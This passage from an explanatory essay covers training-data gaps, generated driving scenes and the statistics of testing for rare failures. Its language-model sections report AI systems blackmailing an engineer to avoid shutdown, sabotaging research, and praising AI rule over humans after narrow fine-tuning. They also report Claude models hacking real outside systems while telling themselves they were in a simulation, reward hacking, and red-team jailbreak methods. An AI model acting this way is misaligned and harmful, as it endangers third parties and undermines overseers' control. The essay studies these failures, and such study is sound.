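where ρ is the share of examples in which the shortcut is right and B is the strength of the shortcut feature relative to the intended one. When ρ is 0.95, B has to exceed only 1.05, but when ρ is 0.6, it has to exceed 2.24. A weak shortcut can therefore escape detection.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence on one network with a method called CHORD. CHORD uses each of several other pretrained networks to produce a candidate split of every class into typical images and exceptions. It then reduces the difference between the two groups in the original network's features and checks whether the supposed exceptions move back towards their own class. Those that do get extra weight when CHORD retrains the last layer.

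The table gives the worst-group accuracies that this paper reports. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" serve as a shortcut.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| Group DRO (2020) | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
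| Balanced last-layer retraining (2022) | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| NSF (2025) | None | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| CHORD (2026) | None | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

CHORD's results are close to or better than those of methods that use group labels, but small differences between rows mean little because scores for the same method vary between papers. Ordinary training on Waterbirds scores 72.6% here, 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's experiments and 57.3% in Kumar's. The large gap on CivilComments also calls for caution, because researchers use two versions of that dataset with different groups, as Hill and colleagues point out.

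CHORD needs a network that already computes the intended features, and it searches for exceptions only among examples that this network places near the wrong class. It also benefits from good proposals from the other networks. When the researchers replaced those proposals with random splits on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%.

Improving accuracy on the worst group can also reduce accuracy elsewhere. On CelebA, CHORD reduced average accuracy from 95.6% to 90.8%. A similar loss on the driving data would add about 48 mistakes per 1,000 scenes, which contain only one stopped bus. Even if missing the bus is far more dangerous than braking needlessly, a car that brakes needlessly that often is unlikely to be acceptable. The engineers therefore need a limit on mistakes in ordinary scenes as well as a target for buses.

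### Generating the missing scenes

Simulation can supply scenes that are too rare or too dangerous to film. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes as the car's cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) would record them. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the layout of the road and the positions of its users, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different action. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck blocking the road.

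Waymo says such simulations prepare its cars for rare situations before the cars encounter them on the road. The announcement includes no measurement of how much training on the generated scenes improves their driving. In its earlier account of its methods, Waymo wrote that "no amount of simulation" could reproduce the range of situations its cars encounter when driving themselves.

Studies outside Waymo have measured some effects of training on generated scenes, mostly on recognising objects. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that many earlier comparisons were unfair, because the model trained on generated scenes and then on real ones got twice as much training as the model trained only on real scenes. Zeng and colleagues corrected this on nuScenes, a standard collection of real driving scenes, by doubling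 the training of the real-only model. That model had a detection score of 38.4 out of 100, while models that used scenes from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

One method inserts computer-made objects into real videos. Adding 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 with normal training, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 with doubled training. These scores cover ordinary scenes, so a larger gain in one rare situation might not show up in them.

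*M4World* (2026) tests one such situation, a truck carrying trees. The researchers adapted a generator using a few clips, then added 500 generated clips to 50,000 real ones. The detector found 69.7% of the trucks, which the paper describes as a substantial improvement, and did about as well as before on ordinary scenes. This is encouraging evidence that generated examples can help when the gap is known, but the test did not cover deciding what to do once the truck is detected.

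Generated scenes can also help a detector work in an unfamiliar place. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) used a detailed virtual copy of one region. A detector trained on real scenes from other regions scored 40.0 in that region. Adding generated scenes, including some from the virtual copy, raised the score to 51.0, slightly above the 48.8 of a detector trained on real scenes from the region itself. The higher-scoring detector was also trained on real scenes from elsewhere, so the comparison does not show that generated scenes are better than real ones.

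Better detection does not guarantee better driving. *OpenLongTail* (2026) tests driving in rare situations such as work zones, but in a simulator. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that gains on artificial scenes may not reduce risk on real roads. A generator asked for dangerous scenes may produce implausible ones, or many versions of the same few. The survey also notes that there is still no standard way to measure realism, coverage of rare situations or the effect on safety.

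Generated images of buses can introduce a new shortcut, just as footage from a single test track can. The model can learn to stop whenever an image looks artificial. The engineers should therefore use the same generator to make scenes where the car should drive on, and test the model on real stopped buses.

### Simulating what nobody thought of

A common objection is that engineers can simulate only the situations they think of. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 rare types of scene from their own driving experience. The researchers then removed those that were hard to reproduce in their simulator, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. This left just over 50, so the collection was limited by the simulator as well as by what the annotators remembered.

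Waymo argues that its World Model can generate things its cars have never recorded, because it was trained on a broad range of videos. This answers only part of the objection, because someone still has to think of a rare case, such as an elephant, and request it. Regret-based training can also find combinations that nobody imagined, but only among those the simulator can produce.

Real recordings can supply examples that people would not think to invent. Waymo says its model can convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own sensors would detect. Engineers could also start from a real event, such as the morning in Austin when one car after another passed a stopped school bus, and vary the weather, the traffic and the position of the children. This would give them many more examples of the situation, but only after it had happened on a real road and someone had recognised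 its importance.

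## Language models trained on a limited set of behaviour examples

Unlike a driving model trained from scratch on driving scenes, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before its developers give it examples of good conduct. It can already write a refusal, an apology or a threat, and the examples have to teach it when to produce each. The examples are few compared with the situations the model will encounter, so it has to generalize from them to requests and tasks they don't cover.

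### From vast text to a few examples

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from websites, books and computer code. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, it trains on requests paired with good replies. Both stages use the same logarithmic loss as the driving model, calculated for each token. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, with rewards for good replies or successful actions. The part of this later training that teaches the model to avoid causing harm is called safety training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most of these methods change the data the model trains on, so they shape its behaviour only indirectly.

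Suppose the developers list 20 kinds of harm, 50 languages and four formats: a single question, a long conversation, a document to edit and a task that requires tools. That makes 20 × 50 × 4 = 4,000 combinations, so 1,000 examples leave at least 3,000 without an example. Pretraining can help fill these gaps, because a model that has learned both French and English may apply a rule it was taught in one language when it uses the other. But the model also learns many kinds of bad behaviour in pretraining, and it may produce them where examples are missing.

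### Whether a thousand examples are enough

The best-known case for using few examples is *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu, Xu and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and replies. In 43% of comparisons, human judges rated its replies as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then a leading model. The researchers' explanation, as summarised in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little instruction data to make use of it. This became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

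LIMA replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was also unreliable in conversations of several turns, which its training data lacked. Adding 30 such conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%, but the researchers first had to notice that this format was missing.

Later studies disagreed about how far the hypothesis holds. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that one study found performance kept improving as developers added more data after pretraining, and argued that the model was learning more than style. It reports that another found that selecting examples with safety disclaimers helped more than adding thousands of generic ones. Both findings can be right if a model learns the style of a good reply from a few examples but needs many more to learn harder skills. The 2025 paper itself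 argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier work suggested.

Developers now often use far more than 1,000 examples. Tulu 3, a public dataset for training models after pretraining, has 939,343. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) examined all of them in *Follow the Gradient* because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safety. They cite a 2024 study in which 100 such examples, selected for their effect on safety, weakened it far more than 100 chosen at random.

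Reddy and colleagues compared each example's gradient with the gradients for unsafe replies and removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of one type of attack by up to 22%, and the models largely kept their abilities. The size of a training set is therefore a poor guide to whether it is sufficient, since a small part of it can counteract the rest.

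### Where safety training reaches less far

Some of the early evidence of gaps came from languages with few examples. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the chatbots of the time were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in widely used ones. Those models are now old, so the figure is no guide to current systems.

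Agent tasks, in which the model uses tools and takes several steps, expose a different gap in the training examples. In a chat, safety mostly means refusing harmful requests, but an agent can also do harm while carrying out a legitimate one. If a user with a full disk asks it to free as much space as possible, it should do so without deleting important files. The rule "refuse harmful requests and do everything else immediately" fits many chat examples but fails here. The examples that distinguish this rule from the intended behaviour are legitimate requests where the model should check something before it acts.

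In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested models on 144 simulated tasks, many of this kind. All 19 models with publicly available weights scored poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut suggests that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agent tasks.

Plaut then trained four of these models to prefer safer ways of completing 72 of the tasks and tested them on the other 72, where their safety improved greatly. A small number of varied tasks was therefore enough to change the models' behaviour, although each task supplied many comparisons between better and worse attempts. When Plaut later trained the models for helpfulness, they kept 84% of the safety gain.

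But the safer models were also less helpful. No order of training produced a model that did well on both measures, even though the data contained attempts that did. These attempts often followed a simple strategy: look up the relevant facts, then offer the user clear options. Plaut suggests, without testing it, that safety training may leave a model at or near a local optimum for helpfulness. If so, training needs a way to reach the better strategy, since the data already contains examples of it.

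Anthropic found a gap in its safety data after testing its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour or the safety training had not covered it, and concluded that gaps in coverage were largely responsible. The vast majority of the safety data had been ordinary chats without tool use.

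Several results support this diagnosis. Better safety data improved behaviour in the dilemmas. Further reinforcement learning did not make it worse, although it should have if the rewards were at fault. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations that safety training didn't cover, the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining and continues the scene as a dramatic story about an AI.

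Format accounted for part of the gap. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to existing safety exercises. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. Even so, training on the altered exercises improved the model's behaviour in the dilemmas slightly but significantly faster than training on plain chats alone.

### When narrow examples spread too widely

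A model can also generalise from its examples much more broadly than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including malicious advice and praise for AI rule over humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

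In two control experiments, models did not change in this way when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate educational purpose. Insecure code therefore had the broad effect only when nothing in the conversation justified it.

Betley and colleagues also found that models became less misaligned when they were trained on fewer distinct examples for the same number of steps. More examples of bad code strengthened a rule that applied far beyond code, whereas in the school bus case, more examples of the rare situation help the model learn the intended rule.

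The rules "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" both fit the 6,000 examples. All the examples are about code, so none distinguishes the two. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training tends to find the general rule. They also used other narrow data, such as bad medical advice, and found that different harmful datasets changed the models' internal workings in much the same direction.

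The models could also learn the narrow rule, but only when the researchers added a penalty for changing the models' answers on other subjects. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one, was more stable (disturbing it did less damage to its fit) and had more influence on how the model handled pretraining text.

This is related to the preference for simple solutions through stability, because a solution that survives disturbance occupies a larger region of parameter settings. In the earlier Bayesian formula, extra examples favour a more complex rule only when it fits them better. If the general rule is simpler than the narrow one and fits at least as well, more examples of insecure code would never favour the narrow rule. To make the model learn it, the developers would need examples of good behaviour on other subjects, or a penalty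 like the one Soligo and colleagues used.

This is only an analogy, because fine-tuning is not Bayesian learning and stability under disturbance is only a rough proxy for the learning coefficient. The analogy also requires "be harmful in general" to be simpler than "write insecure code". Pretraining makes this plausible, since stories and online arguments contain many people who are malicious in general but few who are helpful in every way except that they hide flaws in code. A model may therefore need to change little to imitate the first kind of person.

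Reddy and colleagues looked for the same link in individual examples. They compared the gradients for harmful answers from the fine-tuned models with the gradients for the 6,000 insecure examples and for 6,000 closely matched secure ones. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Training on insecure code can therefore push the parameters in the same direction as training on harmful answers, but the effect is clearer in some models than in others.

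### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find hidden information on a target machine. Their prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

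In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

Anthropic first accepted this reasoning, then tested it. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 the responses the original had received from the systems it was using, one at a time and without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also restarted the model from points partway through the incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued its attack, and stopped only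 when the evidence was unambiguous. A sincere mistake about its surroundings therefore does not fully explain what it did.

An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but usually carried on when the investigators reran that part of the incident. The other two models did not rely on the idea of a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 assumed much the same about the machines it attacked.

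Anthropic identifies two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness means persisting with a task even when that could cause harm.

### Whether missing examples were a cause

The immediate cause was the configuration error. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it names gaps in the training examples as one of several possible contributors.

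Anthropic suggests that the models may be biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments were simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 correctly judged that a website or application was fake and used this to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive actions. Assuming a simulation therefore works as a shortcut, and only examples with real systems would show where it fails.

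Developers can't safely supply such examples by letting a model attack real systems during training, but they can reward restraint in simulations, so that the right action no longer depends on whether the model thinks it is in one. Anthropic similarly considers it a concern if a model concludes that aggressive actions are acceptable because it is in a simulation, even when it is right about being in one.

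Faulty rewards are a second possible contributor. Some training tasks could not be solved in the intended way, and models tried improper methods, such as guessing passwords. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, or earning rewards in ways the designers did not intend, is the main reason some models tried to escape test environments more often than others. More examples of the same tasks would not help, because the tasks need correcting. However, milder biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it.

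Anthropic created the clearest gap in the data by choice. It had built early versions of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. In one kind, a legitimate barrier makes a task impossible, and the model earns the reward only by accepting failure without trying to get round the barrier. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazier. It now calls leaving them out a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

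A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider range of boundary exercises. It then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The copy averaged about 5.2 before the extra training and about 2.8 after it, while the finished Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. The exercises appear to reduce biased reasoning substantially but not eliminate it. The comparison relies on simulated scenarios and another model's grading, and does not establish that the extra training would have prevented the real incident.

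Newer models also do better, but the reasons are harder to separate because Anthropic had both added boundary exercises and repaired or removed faulty tasks. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after concluding that their surroundings were fake, which was true in these tests.

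### More cases or better reasons

Developers can respond to a gap in the training data by adding examples of the missing situations. They can also teach the model why the right action is right, so that it can work out what to do in situations the examples don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two approaches on Claude Sonnet 4, using three kinds of fictional dilemma in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved in 22% of tests.

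First, they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an AI acting properly in very similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new replies with instructions that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in the new examples still acted properly, but it was more likely to discuss its values and reasons. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

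| Extra training data | Approximate amount | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right actions with reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Right actions with reasons, more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the examples in the last row, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give advice. Training on them matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though they were much less like the test. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in a broader assessment.

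Including the AI's reasons in training examples may help because they exclude more of the unintended rules a model could learn. A reply in which the AI ignores the chance to blackmail someone fits many rules, including "never mention affairs". If the reply also explains that threatening people is wrong even when a goal is at stake, the model has to predict that explanation too, and a rule about affairs would not produce it.

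But the experiment does not fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the replies' quality. In a final step, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The unrevised replies were already meant to follow the constitution, so including some kind of explanation was not enough.

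Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on examples close to the test can also make misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. After training on dilemmas similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

Developers can also explain the reasons for conduct before giving any examples of it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training models on documents that discuss a specification, a written account of how the model should behave. Their first demonstration used examples of cheese preferences, such as favouring cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect valuing affordable things or valuing American ones.

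One model was first trained on documents explaining the cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents explaining them by attachment to America. Both were then trained on the same cheese examples, which fit either explanation. The first model then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

The researchers then tested the method on dilemmas in which an AI agent learns that it may be replaced. The example conversations were simple chats, so the models had to generalise from them to a task with tools. Training on both documents and examples reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples with step-by-step reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively. For the first model, neither the documents nor the examples alone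 came close to the combined result, and Li and colleagues conclude that the two are complementary.

They also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that also trained on the documents did as well as models that trained on 10 to 60 times as many examples without them. Total data did not fall by the same factor, because the documents themselves came to 41 million tokens. For one model, training on examples with reasoning caught up at the largest sizes, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. Reasons therefore seem to matter most when examples are scarce, at least in tests of this difficulty.

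More detailed rules can help too. Li and colleagues started with five rules and expanded them with either explanations or many subrules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. In one model, this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In the other, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

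These results come mainly from fictional dilemmas and models smaller than the most capable ones. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work, and they write that the methods are no substitute for good reinforcement learning. If a training task rewards cheating, a model may learn to cheat even if its training documents explain honesty well.

OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the company's specification around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The aim is for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is testing new ways to teach these values and that the company admits its models "do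 not yet fully reflect" the specification. Constantin gives no measured effects, so the evidence for training on reasons comes mostly from Anthropic and its research fellows.

The choice of examples still matters when a specification explains its reasons. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which faithfulness to the user and avoiding harm call for the same reply cannot teach a model which to follow when they conflict.

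## How much testing shows that rare failures are rare enough

A model can behave differently from what its developers intended even if they cover every situation on their list, collect plenty of examples and explain the reasons for each rule. Copies of one network trained on the same data can also behave very differently in rare cases, as McCoy, Min and Linzen found with BERT. Developers therefore have to judge whether they have enough data by testing how the model behaves in new situations. If a failure happens only once in thousands of cases, they need a very large number of tests.

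### The rule of three

Suppose the engineers want their driving model to pass a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. They test it on n new bus scenes, and it stops every time. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·p)

The engineers now look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−n·p) to 0.05 gives n · p = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

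p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A model with a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once. The probability that this model's rate is below the limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely a high failure rate was before testing.

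Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no one observed in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients and also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 scenes with a stopped bus. If they sample at random and a stopped bus appears in 1 scene in 1,000, they need about 30 million scenes. A fleet recording 10,000 scenes a day would take more than eight years to collect that many.

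A failure during the test raises the limit. With one failure, the limit is the rate at which one failure or none would have a 5% chance:

e^(−n·p) · (1 + n·p) = 0.05

This gives n · p ≈ 4.74. The table repeats the calculation for more failures.

| Failures | Upper limit after 30,000 bus scenes | Bus scenes needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Total scenes if sampled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 million |
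| 1 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 47,400 | 47 million |
| 2 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 63,000 | 63 million |
| 5 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 105,000 | 105 million |

The engineers should decide before the test how many failures to allow. If they plan for 30,000 scenes but extend the test to 47,400 after a single failure, a model that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable models. A model that fails once in 20,000 scenes fails half as often as the target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 scenes without a failure. For a model that fails once in 100,000 scenes, the chance is 74%.

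### Arguments from miles driven

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

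Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If they caused 20% fewer deaths, a company would have to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its rates imply about 182 such crashes, compared with 1,023 for human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to make this difference statistically clear, but Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

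The threshold of 275 million miles also applies only if neither the system nor how people use it changes, as Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list. Waymo's total combines many software versions, and dividing it by version would leave too few miles for many comparisons. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways.

An average over cities can hide differences between them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the IIHS study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both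 results can be right because the IIHS data end in 2024 and include less serious crashes.

A fleet can also have a good overall record and still fail repeatedly in one rare situation, as Waymo's cars have at stopped school buses. Driving past a stopped bus usually injures nobody, so it seldom appears in crash statistics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cars meet a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles and that 1 illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. In 271.3 million miles, they would meet about 27,000 stopped buses. Even if they drove past every one, this would add only about 27 injury crashes, and the reduction in such crashes would fall from 82% to 80%.

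Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough before releasing it, using a safety case and several kinds of tests. It uses this crash record only later, to check that process.

### What red-team tests can establish

Developers of language models have the same problem with harmful answers. Many use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for relying on the results: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those the model will receive in use, and good behaviour must carry over to inputs outside the test.

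To judge sample size, Kaur calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would produce a clean result by luck.

| True failure rate | Clean result with 520 prompts | With 2,100 | With 10,000 | Prompts needed to reduce this to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

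AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Passing all of them is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would still pass them all more than half the time. The largest of the eight collections Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Current tests are therefore large enough to detect common failures but far too small to rule out very rare ones.

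Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model fails either 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 2,000. The odds in favour of the worse rate change by a factor of

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

So a clean result on AdvBench lowers those odds by only about a quarter. Reducing them tenfold takes about 4,600 prompts. If both failure rates were 100 times lower, the same reduction would take about 460,000 prompts, well above Kaur's feasibility limit of 100,000. For such rare harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests.

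A skilled search can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team finds a serious failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 prompts without a failure in the previous example. The whole search counts as one test, however many prompts the team tries, because each attempt builds on the last.

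The red team has to estimate both rates. Kaur suggests measuring the 90% rate on a model known to have the fault, which for the driving engineers could be one trained without any bus scenes. If their search seldom exposes the fault in that model, finding nothing in the new model is weak evidence that the fault is absent.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another collection of test prompts with 9,089 real user requests to check whether the tests represent real use. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Some difference is intentional, since the tests imitate attackers and the real requests came from ordinary use. But a test with no failures limits the failure rate in real use only if there is good reason to think the test resembles that use. For example, testing the driving model on 30,000 bus scenes filmed on sunny afternoons would not establish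 how it behaves on dark mornings.

Good behaviour may also depend on the exact wording of the test. A model can learn to refuse a familiar request but comply when someone puts it in the past tense, translates it or presents it as role-play. Kaur therefore recommends reporting results for reworded requests and new types of attack. AI developers often leave out even basic figures. In nine of their public documents, Kaur found only one harm measure with exact numbers for both failures and tests.

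### Leaked and dependent tests

A scene is no longer a fair test once it, or a near-copy, has entered the training data. If 20,000 of the engineers' 30,000 test scenes show encounters that also appear in training, only the other 10,000 count, and finding no failures in those gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate.

Engineers can also weaken a test by reusing it. If they train the model on a scene where it failed, its later success on that scene is little evidence that it rarely fails on others. They might also test 20 versions of the model on the same 30,000 scenes and release one that passes. Even if every version fails on 1 scene in 10,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through the test without failing, assuming their failures are independent.

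AMLAS requires a separate team to hold hidden test data, which helps against both problems. Developers of language models may train on public tests, so Kaur proposes that independent organisations keep some test collections for these models private.

Related tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose the 30,000 scenes come from 1,200 bus stops, 25 from each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results at the same stop. They are equivalent to about 8,800 independent scenes by the earlier formula for effective sample size, so the limit on the failure rate when no failures are found is about 3.4 in 10,000. Kaur applies the same correction to prompts written from a common template, but warns that it is approximate and recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly.

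Repeated answers to the same prompt are also related. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports problems with four of 328 prompts. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers, so readers can estimate the share of prompts that caused problems but not the share of answers that were harmful.

### Predicting rare failures from smaller tests

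A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. For the school bus, engineers could record how far from the bus the car stopped. For a language model, they can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request, even if no harmful answer appeared in the test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) use these probabilities to predict the worst case among many more requests. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. They plot these against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, fit a straight line and extend it.

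Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, 1 in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The highest probability for any single request is then predicted to be about 10^(−2.7), or 1 in 460, among 10,000 requests, and about 10^(−1.8), or 1 in 60, among 100,000.

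When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. These forecasts are accurate enough for an early warning, but not for deciding whether a failure rate is just above or below a target. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

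The method assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as the requests a model receives in use, and that the line continues beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail badly on real requests. They used prompts marked as toxic and predicted the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The predictions were too low for all eleven models, in one illustrated case by a factor of about 60.

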